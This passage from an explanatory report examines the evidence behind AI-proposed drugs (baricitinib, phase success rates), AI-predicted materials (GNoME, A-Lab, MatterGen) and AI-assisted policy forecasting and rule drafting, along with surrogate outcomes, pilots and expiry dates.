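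Larger trials followed. In one with 1,525 patients, baricitinib didn't significantly reduce the share who got worse, the trial's main measure, but 8 percent of patients given the drug died, compared with 13 percent of those given placebo. In RECOVERY, a British trial, 514 of 4,148 patients given baricitinib died within 28 days (12.4 percent), compared with 546 of 4,008 given usual care (13.6 percent). It took thousands of patients to detect such a small difference reliably. The FDA gave baricitinib regular approval for COVID-19 in May 2022.

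So regulators got an answer quickly without skipping the trials. The drug's safety record let researchers go straight to large trials, hospitals were full of eligible patients, and nearly all patients had recovered or died within a month. RECOVERY also saved time by testing one drug after another in the same hospitals instead of setting up a new trial for each.

The case of hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug that had also seemed a sensible treatment for COVID-19, shows what could have happened otherwise. The FDA authorised it for emergency use in March 2020 on much weaker evidence. Within three months the RECOVERY trial found that 27 percent of patients on it had died, compared with 25 percent on usual care, and the FDA revoked the authorisation.

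Baricitinib is a real success for AI, though perhaps a smaller one than it first appears. Its benefit probably comes mainly from reducing inflammation, and doctors were already trying other anti-inflammatory drugs. Researchers also used computers to suggest many other existing drugs for COVID-19, and we remember baricitinib because it worked. BenevolentAI's own lead drug, an eczema cream, failed to relieve itching or inflammation in a phase 2 trial in 2023.

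### Success rates by phase

Estimates of how often AI-proposed drugs succeed have to include the forgotten ones. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues, mostly from Boston Consulting Group, examined more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in their analysis, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2.

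In the newest analysis, the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a health data company, compared drugs from small companies that used AI with drugs from similar companies that did not. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that the AI group's phase 1 success rate was 75 percent over the latest three years, well above that of its peers. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few AI drugs had finished phase 3 to compare.

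| | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 52% | 28.9% |
| AI drugs, Jayatunga and colleagues | 87.5% (21 of 24) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| AI drugs from small companies, IQVIA | 75% | About the same as similar companies |

The first row is from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*, which also gives an approval rate of 8.1 percent for all drugs entering trials. The usual estimate is about 10 percent. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) found an average of about 14 percent for large companies. They argue that earlier estimates covered too short a period or relied on biased methods.

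The 40 percent success rate of AI drugs in phase 2 is higher than the ordinary 28.9 percent, but it comes from only ten drugs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. Even if AI drugs had exactly the ordinary chance of success, four or more out of ten would succeed about one time in three. The financial data company PitchBook compares the two rates in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, and suggests that AI companies may be choosing better targets. IQVIA's comparison is more informative because it matches companies by size and period, and it found no advantage.

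The phase 1 result is much harder to attribute to luck. If each drug had a 52 percent chance of success, 21 or more successes out of 24 would happen less than once in 3,000 tries. Selective reporting could explain at least part of it, though. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements, and small companies have more reason to announce a success than to publicise a drug they have dropped. If eight more drugs had failed phase 1 without being counted, the true success rate would be 21 of 32, or 66 percent, and much of the advantage would disappear.

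The drugs in these counts may also have been easier to get through phase 1. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work with familiar biology and chemistry, where unexpected safety problems are less likely. Roland agrees, saying that the largest group in the IQVIA data used AI to design molecules for known targets. Jayatunga and colleagues also included old drugs with new uses, many of which had already been through safety trials. We can't use a success rate for such a mixture to predict how a new molecule for a new target will do.

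IQVIA tried to deal with loose labels by including only drugs for which it could verify the use of AI, which left a fairly small group. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a larger tally of 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and 8 had completed phase 2. Many trials were still running, so the drugs that had not completed a phase can't all be counted as failures.

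### Where AI drugs fail

Suppose AI raises the phase 1 success rate to 75 percent and changes nothing else. About 54 percent of ordinary drugs that pass phase 2 go on to approval, judging from the rates above. If that holds for AI drugs too, 100 drugs entering trials would end up like this:

| Outcome | All drugs | AI drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Fail in phase 1 | 48 | 25 |
| Fail in phase 2 | 37 | 53 |
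| Fail later | 7 | 10 |
| Reach approval | 8 | 12 |

Four more successes out of every 100 would be an increase of roughly half. With the higher rates that Jayatunga and colleagues found, about 19 would reach approval, and about four out of five would still fail. Boston Consulting Group concluded, according to ProMarket, that the net effect is positive but modest. That conclusion also assumes phase 3 success rates stay the same.

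"Failure" here includes drugs that companies dropped for other reasons. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, looked safe in phase 1, but its developers dropped it. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, such decisions can depend on competition and business strategy as well as on the molecule. Exscientia, an AI drug company that later merged with Recursion, stopped one programme after a competitor's results suggested that the same kind of drug wouldn't work very well.

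The increase in phase 2 failures makes sense if AI is better at chemistry than at understanding disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while phase 2 tests whether acting on its target helps patients. A well-designed molecule can therefore pass phase 1 and still fail phase 2 because acting on its target doesn't help.

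On these figures, a regulator should be somewhat more hopeful about an AI drug entering phase 1 than about other drugs. But once it has passed phase 1, its chance of eventual approval is about 16 percent, the same as for any other drug at that stage, so there is no good reason to ask for less evidence that it works.

More drugs also reach the slower and more expensive trials. Of every 100 drugs entering phase 1, 75 would need a phase 2 trial instead of 52. Roland reports that drug development overall took longer in 2025, partly because trials were slow to enrol patients. AI companies may therefore find good molecules faster but wait longer to learn whether they work.

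## Laboratory tests of materials proposed by AI

Chemists have spent years disputing whether some of the best-known AI-proposed materials were new, and researchers have tested few of them for any practical use. AI-proposed materials should still be much easier to check than AI-proposed drugs, because a laboratory can often make a new crystal and examine it within days, whereas drug developers may have to follow patients for years.

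### From predicted crystal to useful material

A new material has to pass several checks before it is worth using:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Computed stability | Should these atoms hold together as this crystal instead of forming other compounds? |
| Synthesis | Can a laboratory make it? |
| Confirmed structure | Is the product really the predicted crystal, and is it new? |
| Useful property | Does it conduct, resist heat or do whatever else its users need? |
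| Safety | Does it harm workers, users or the environment? |
| Performance in use | Does it still work after years in a real product, at an acceptable cost? |

The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) asks researchers to state whether they are reporting a design, a material they have made, a measured property or a confirmed claim. The largest published counts are of designs that have passed only a computational stability check.

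To check whether a proposed crystal is stable, a computer estimates its energy and compares it with the energies of other compounds that the same atoms could form. The crystal counts as stable if no combination of those compounds has a lower energy. The usual calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero, includes only compounds that somebody has thought of, and does not show how to make the crystal. Computed stability is therefore a proxy, like tumour shrinkage in a cancer trial, and a material that passes the check can still be useless.

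### GNoME

Google DeepMind's AI system GNoME produced the most famous of these counts. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that GNoME generated more than a billion candidates by altering known crystals. A neural network estimated their energies, and slower physics calculations checked the most promising ones and supplied training data for the next round. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that looked stable when compared with previously known compounds. About 381,000 of them still looked stable when they were also compared with one another.

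More than 80 percent of the structures that the final model picked passed the physics calculation. But this check compares one computation with another, so further rounds of training could not correct a mistake in the physics calculation itself. Small errors also matter. The final model's average error was 11 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, so a crystal whose predicted energy is 5 meV per atom lower than its competitors' may be unstable. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between predicting a crystal's energy and identifying which crystals are stable.

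Other scientists had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals, which suggests that computed stability is informative. We can't turn 736 out of 381,000 into a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. GNoME also didn't lead to those 736 discoveries, and *the alphafold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says its writer knows of no new material that has come out of the project.

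*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) found "scant evidence" of entries in the public database that were at once credible, novel and useful. Nearly 42,000 of the 384,870 entries contained highly radioactive elements, such as plutonium and actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so nobody is likely to build anything from actinium compounds.

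Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found that all ten had known types of structure. Ten is a small sample, and if a quarter of the database had unfamiliar structures, there would be about a 6 percent chance of drawing none. But they also found a reason to expect the problem throughout the database. GNoME often put very similar elements, such as the rare earths terbium and samarium, in separate fixed positions. In a hot furnace, such atoms usually mix at random over the same positions, and the product is often a slight variant of a known compound.

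They thought GNoME's overall compositions were credible and expected some of the entries to be new. But they objected to calling the entries materials before anyone had shown that they were useful.

### The A-Lab

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that a robot laboratory could make such compounds almost unaided. In the A-Lab, AI models suggest recipes, robots mix and heat powders, and software interprets the results. The team originally claimed to have made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days (Chemistry World, 2024).

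The software identified each product by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a powder in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and the software compared this pattern with the one expected from the target. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined all the claimed products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, including two that the original team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements shared positions that the prediction had assigned to one element each. Most of the others were either materials already reported or mixtures of known compounds.

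Leeman and colleagues think the A-Lab mainly looked for evidence that it had made the target. A chemist trying to make a new compound from three elements should also check whether known compounds of those elements explain the pattern equally well. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes an automatic search that does some of this checking in seconds. It found close matches for the A-Lab's products in the main database of known crystals, including two with the same composition.

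Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with further data supporting the syntheses. He accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers then checked this work. They confirmed 36 of 40 claimed successes, found the other four inconclusive, and dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

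The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reports 36 successes from 57 targets. It counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues would often call the same powder a known compound. The A-Lab is still a considerable feat of automation, but the correction removes the claim that made it famous. A 2026 review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still repeats the original figure of 41 new compounds.

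Computed stability may also reveal little about success in the laboratory. The A-Lab team saw no clear relationship between a target's computed stability and whether the robots could make it, although they had already excluded targets that looked clearly unstable. Only 30 percent of the 353 recipes worked.

Even at this laboratory's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, trying all 381,000 of GNoME's crystals would take more than 300 years. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect automated idea generation to create this kind of backlog at the laboratory bench.

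### MatterGen

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, designs crystals to have a requested property. As a demonstration, its developers asked for a material that is very hard to compress and made one of the materials it proposed, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. They acknowledged that the two metals were disordered in the sample, but presented the compound as new.

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that the material made from MatterGen's design matches a compound that chemists first reported in 1971 and that was in MatterGen's reference data. The known compound has equal amounts of chromium and tantalum, whereas the design had twice as much chromium as tantalum. Juelsholt re-analysed Microsoft's X-ray data and found that the sample had about 57 percent chromium and 43 percent tantalum, closer to the known compound than to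 the design. The original analysis had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorted its estimate of the proportions.

Nobody had reported MatterGen's exact composition before, and chemists disagree about whether a new mixture in a familiar series counts as a new material. The mixture could have been valuable if it had performed better than the known compound, but it is easier to compress. Its bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, is 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound. Juelsholt found no earlier reports of most of MatterGen's other published designs, so this one example doesn't show that the system only rediscovers old compounds.

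### What laboratories have made since

A better test is to choose many predictions, try to make them all and report the failures. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of 34 compounds from three large databases, which depend heavily on the same kind of physics calculation that GNoME used. The researchers melted the ingredients together, heated some samples for another week, and compared the X-ray patterns with both ordered and disordered structures.

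Eight of the 34 targets formed the predicted crystal or a closely competing structure of the same composition. Three of these eight were already in older papers that the first search had missed. By the researchers' strictest standard, only three of the 34 were entirely new compounds that formed an ordered structure predicted to be stable. Ten other targets came out disordered, although for three of them X-rays could not rule out the predicted order. In two of those three, the X-rays had to distinguish iron from cobalt, which scatter them almost identically.

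Results elsewhere have varied widely. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, Gautier and colleagues searched one well-understood chemical family, and Narayan and colleagues used a similar method on sulfides and selenides. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) chose targets using an AI model that estimates whether a laboratory can make a compound.

| Test | Targets tried | Made | Made and not previously reported |
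|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline* | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Small teams have also found a few new crystals. According to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University, one group used AI to choose six targets and found a new crystal of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen, though Di Gianluca and colleagues note that this was not one of the predicted compounds. A team led from Singapore found two more in 2025.

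Gautier's group may have done so well because it chose compounds with a large margin of stability. Its purest products were more stable than competing compounds by at least 130 meV per atom, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in the 2026 test. In that test, 11 targets had a reasonable margin, a low predicted chance of disorder and a structure predicted to stay stable as its atoms vibrate. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers identified this combination after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that better filters could save much laboratory work.

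Di Gianluca and colleagues tested whether the compounds form, but not whether they are useful. At least half the atoms in each of the three new compounds are platinum, which would make them expensive for most purposes. In 2024, a team from Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory went further by screening about 32 million candidates by computer, then making a solid battery electrolyte that replaces some of the lithium with sodium and testing it in the laboratory. A commercial battery also has to survive years of charging, and testing that takes much longer than the screening did.

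### The paper MIT disowned

In late 2024 an MIT doctoral student posted a paper that seemed to show AI helping at every stage of materials research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported on 1,018 scientists at a large American company, which had supposedly given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams at different times. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes.

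No journal had published the paper, but newspapers covered it, other researchers cited it, and two leading MIT economists praised it. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts with those economists, who reported the doubts to the university. That May, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be removed from the public archive where the student had posted it.

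MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its findings, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong with the paper. For about six months, people used it as evidence that AI helps materials scientists a great deal, partly because there was no other study like it. It would have been sensible to ask for data from a second company, or at least confirmation from the first, before relying on it. The episode doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists.

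### How the US reviews new chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to sell a new industrial chemical normally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before manufacturing it, so that the agency can review its safety. Laboratories can make small amounts for research without this review. The law doesn't cover drugs or pesticides, which have their own rules.

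Companies must submit any safety data they have, but the law doesn't require a standard set of toxicity tests before they apply. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. EPA scientists fill the gaps by looking at similar chemicals and using computer models that predict toxicity from a molecule's structure, so reviewers often rely on a proxy for safety as well.

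Predictions of a chemical's hazards work best when it resembles chemicals already tested. A slight variant of a known compound may be disappointing as a discovery, but its hazards are easier to predict. If an AI system found unfamiliar chemicals, reviewers would have less evidence about their hazards.

Until 2016, a company could generally start making a new chemical if the EPA had not acted by the end of the review period, much as drug companies could with new drugs under the 1938 law. Congress then required the agency to reach a decision on every new chemical. If the EPA lacks enough information, it has to restrict the chemical and can demand tests, though it must reduce animal testing where possible.

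The EPA's reviews of new chemicals often run late. In May 2025 the agency said that its reviews of more than 500 new chemicals were past the legal deadline, and announced that it would add over 130 technical staff to work on these and on delayed pesticide reviews. That September it began giving priority to new chemicals for data centres, including data centres that run AI. In January 2026 a House subcommittee considered a draft bill that would change the law, partly to speed up reviews. Like priority review for drugs, extra staff and priority for some chemicals can shorten the wait without lowering the safety standard, but a change in the law could lower it.

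There is a good case for faster reviews. The 1976 law let roughly 60,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without this kind of review, so delaying a safer replacement can keep people exposed to a more harmful one.

### When mistakes are hard to reverse

About 250 of the A-Lab's recipes failed, which mainly wasted some powder and furnace time. At the success rate Di Gianluca and colleagues found, a laboratory would need about 11 attempts for each new compound, which may well be worthwhile. Researchers can sensibly act on a weak proxy when they are only deciding what to make next.

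Selling a chemical widely is much riskier than testing it in a laboratory. In the late 1920s chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor very toxic, unlike several gases then in use. In 1974 other chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, a danger that no ordinary toxicity test would have revealed. In 1987 countries agreed to cut production, but scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until about 2066.

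Letting companies sell a material on condition that they test it later can also go wrong. In 2009 the EPA let DuPont manufacture GenX chemicals to replace a long-lasting chemical used to make non-stick coatings. DuPont had to capture nearly all emissions and do more toxicity tests. In 2017 residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX from a factory upstream was in their drinking water. The factory had also been releasing it as a by-product of an older process, which the EPA's order did not cover. In 2021 the agency set a very low safe daily dose, based on liver damage in animals.

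When the FDA withdraws a drug, doctors can stop prescribing it and most patients' exposure soon ends. GenX remains in water long after a factory stops releasing it, and the people who drink that water never chose the risk. Researchers also can't ethically run a randomised trial that exposes people to an industrial pollutant, so they have to look for harm in animals or in communities already exposed.

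## Evidence on policies proposed or predicted by AI

A public policy, like an industrial pollutant, can affect people who never agreed to it. Patients can refuse a new drug, but people on welfare can't opt out of a change to its rules.

Governments also test policies much less than companies test drugs. They can usually adopt a policy without showing an agency evidence that it works, and a law that applies to everyone at once leaves no comparison group. Once a policy is in force, its sponsors generally have no duty to confirm that it helps. Tech Policy Press points out that US agencies do have to explain a new rule, defend any model they used to justify it and respond to public comments. Those duties cover the agency's reasoning before the rule takes effect and don't require it to check the results afterwards.

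### Predicting the results of experiments

AI might make up for some of this missing evidence if it could predict a policy's effects. Researchers check such predictions by asking a language model to forecast experimental results that were not in its training data.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 Americans. They asked GPT-4 to respond as various Americans would to each version of the survey, and used the difference in its answers between versions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. For unpublished studies, it was 0.90.

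However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation doesn't measure this error, because a model that doubled every effect would still rank them perfectly. An official could use such a model to choose the best of five programmes, but not to decide whether any of them was worth its cost.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used studies closer to real policy, nearly all of them randomised trials. Six models read the researchers' published plans, without internet access, and forecast results that came out after the models' knowledge cut-offs. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave a range for each answer, meant to contain the result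 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75 and 83 percent of the time.

If 17.5 percent of people claim a benefit they are entitled to, one standard deviation is 38 percentage points, and an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2 points. A forecast that accurate can distinguish a reform that raises take-up by ten points from one with no effect, but it can't do the same for a reform that raises take-up by one point.

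These forecasts are impressive, and they may well be better than an official's guess for a decision that nobody will ever test in a trial. But Vivalt could match only about a tenth of the original 14,103 questions closely enough to a usable published result. Few of the results were negative, so the study provides little evidence on whether a model would recognise a harmful policy. Researchers had also already thought these programmes worth testing. If an AI system instead searched thousands of policies for the highest forecast, it would be selecting partly for overestimates, as in Scannell and Bosley's model of drug screening.

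Models do worse when an effect depends on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Officials often need to know about interactions, such as whether a training scheme that helps young people also helps older ones. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that some models that predict behaviour from descriptions of a task fail badly under new conditions, sometimes even reversing the true relationship. A truly new policy is a new condition of this kind, and the usual validation tests did not detect the problem.

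### Drafting and repealing rules

Governments have mostly used AI to write and delete rules faster. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, planned to have an AI tool analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and mark about half for deletion. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which draws on Washington Post reporting, says the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. One housing department employee said the tool had made several errors.

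FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, and HUD staff would make the final decision. Staff were told to treat elimination as "the default case" and to write down their reasons if they disagreed. Repealing a rule is also a policy and can do harm, but staff had to give reasons only for keeping one. It is unclear whether HUD has rescinded any rule because of the tool.

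ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and said, "We want good enough." Writing a rule can otherwise take months or years. Some of that time is surely wasted, and delay can leave people exposed to a danger the agency already understands. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to find mistakes in the drafts.

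Ascher (2026) argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that an agency should generate only as much text as its staff can properly review, and should avoid using AI where checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but can't easily check a claim that it fits all of them.

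Outsiders can't do much of this checking either. The law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules and that AI-written text can pass unnoticed (paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). AI-drafted rules have no equivalent of the label on a drug with accelerated approval, which describes the limits of the evidence. Researchers who wanted to test whether such rules work better or worse than others wouldn't know which ones to study.

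### The few tested outcomes

There is therefore very little tested evidence on the outcomes of AI-proposed policies. There seems to be no published evaluation of how people fared under a rule that a language model drafted, or after the repeal of a rule that one selected. The closest evidence comes from older and narrower systems.

In the summer of 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani et al., 2021) estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. Eva's problem was unusually easy because laboratories returned results within a day or two and the number of infections found was close to what the government cared about. Eva also reserved some tests for groups of travellers with little data, which kept it from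 relying entirely on old data.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues (2022) had an AI system design a rule for sharing out money in an online investment game. A majority of players preferred it to rules designed by people. This was a fair test of the rule, but the game had small stakes and ended quickly, whereas a real tax changes where people work and invest over many years.

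### Combining early results

Most policies are more like that tax than border testing. A preschool programme may take 30 years to affect adult earnings, so officials have to rely on proxies. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several early outcomes into one prediction of the later outcome.

The method needs two sets of data. In one, researchers know who received the programme and what happened soon afterwards. In the other, they know people's early and long-term outcomes, but not who received any programme. They use the second set to learn how early outcomes predict the long-term one, and apply that formula to both groups in the first. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect. In the simplest version,

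long-term effect = sum of (effect on each early outcome × its weight in the prediction).

If a scheme raises early employment by 12 points, and each point predicts half a point of long-term employment, the estimate is 6 points.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** after researchers adjust for people's starting characteristics, who received the programme is unrelated to how they would have fared anyway. Randomisation ensures this.
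- **Surrogacy:** the programme affects the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes in the index. This is the condition that Prentice set for medical surrogates.
- **Comparability:** early outcomes predict the long-term outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California programme of the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial with 5,445 people in Riverside County had found that the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside and tried to predict it from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

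| Early data used | Assuming the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After 18 months the index was nearly right. Assuming the early effect would continue gave almost double the true figure, because the effect later faded. But the researchers could tell that 18 months was long enough only because they had the nine-year results. An official who had stopped at three months would have predicted 1.1 points and might have cancelled a good programme. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library that records which early measures have worked for which kinds of programme.

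The method has been less accurate elsewhere. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared it with the actual results of nine long-running trials in developing countries and found that it tended to underestimate the effects.

Online companies have much more experience with this problem, since the largest of them run over 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from such companies. The experts thought that an effect rarely changes direction over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. But when Facebook removed some checks on the quality of posts for a random group of users, their activity was higher after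 one month and lower after two years. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Two months is a short time in public policy, and few governments have a stock of past experiments to check their proxies against.

### Early gains that reversed

A preschool programme in Tennessee followed the same pattern as the Facebook experiment. The state offers a free year of pre-kindergarten to four-year-olds from poor families. Where too many families applied, researchers assigned places by lottery, which created a randomised trial of 2,990 children.

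At the end of the year, the children who had attended knew more letters, words and numbers than the others, but the others had caught up by the end of kindergarten. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) found in *Effects of a statewide pre-kindergarten program on children's achievement and behavior through sixth grade* that, by sixth grade, the children who had won a place scored lower in reading, mathematics and science than those who had not, and had more often broken school rules or been placed in special education.

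Nobody knows why the early gains were followed by losses. The early tests covered only children whose parents agreed to them, so the gains are less certain than the later losses, which came from state records for nearly everyone. But a surrogate index built on ordinary school records would probably have failed here. It would have predicted a benefit, because children who know more letters at five generally do better at eleven. The programme must also have affected the children in some way that the early tests missed.

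School test scores are themselves a proxy for how children fare as adults, and they can mislead in the other direction. Boston also used lotteries to assign preschool places. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) found that attending a public preschool had no detectable effect on children's later state test scores, but made them an estimated 8 or so percentage points more likely to go to college straight after high school. If Boston had judged its preschools by those test scores, it might have closed a programme that worked.

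### Smaller effects at scale

Even when a trial measures the right outcome, the published effect may be much larger than a government can expect. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied nudges, which are small changes such as a reminder or a clearer letter. It compared trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American teams that test nudges for governments.

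| | Increase in take-up | Relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Government nudge teams | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

The researchers attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. A small trial can detect only a large effect, so if journals prefer clear successes, the small trials they publish will mainly be those where the effect was large or looked large by chance. Most of the remaining gap arose because the two groups had tested different kinds of nudge. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the same nudge loses five-sixths of its effect when a government adopts it.

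A gain of 1.4 points can still be worthwhile if it comes from a letter that costs almost nothing. But it is smaller than the 2-point error in the earlier example of a GPT-6 Astra forecast, so a forecast with that much error often couldn't distinguish a typical government nudge from one that has no effect. A model trained on journal articles may also reproduce their inflated effect estimates, which could be one reason GPT-4 overestimated effects.

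### Pilots, staged roll-out and expiry dates

Governments can copy parts of accelerated approval by trying a policy on a few people, introducing it in stages, or giving it an expiry date.

A pilot limits the harm if the policy fails, but it may not show what will happen when the government runs the policy itself. In Kenya, one trial tested hiring extra teachers on short contracts. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold et al., 2018) reports that pupils' scores rose where a charity ran the scheme but not where the government did.

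Officials may also ignore a pilot's results. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos found that 30 American cities had adopted the nudges from only 27 percent of the 73 trials they had run. The strength of the evidence made little difference, but cities were much more likely to adopt a nudge if it changed a letter they already sent.

Staged roll-out can provide a comparison group without permanently denying anyone the policy. In the late 1990s Mexico began paying poor mothers whose children went to school and had health checks. It could not afford to start everywhere at once, so it randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation to begin first, and the others waited about a year and a half. School enrolment rose more in the villages that started early. These results helped the programme survive a change of governing party in 2000 and expand across the country.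 But once the waiting villages joined, researchers no longer had a group without the programme for comparison. Cancer researchers face the same problem when patients in the control group switch to the new drug. Staged roll-out is therefore better suited to policies that take effect within a year or two than to slower ones, such as preschool.

A law with an expiry date ends unless legislators renew it, which in principle should force them to look at the evidence. A drug with accelerated approval, by contrast, stays on sale until the company or the FDA withdraws it.

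In practice, legislatures often renew temporary laws without much review. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which finally lapsed in 2020. Congress also passed a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015. Companies that benefit from a temporary policy have good reason to lobby to keep it, just as patients and drug makers do when the FDA proposes withdrawing a drug's approval.

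Some expiry dates do end policies. Canada's parliament debated two anti-terrorism powers in 2007 and voted not to renew them, though it restored them six years later. The American ban on certain semi-automatic rifles expired in 2004, after a government-funded evaluation had concluded that it was too early to judge the law's effect on gun violence. Congress had set the expiry date ten years earlier, without knowing how long it would take to measure that effect.

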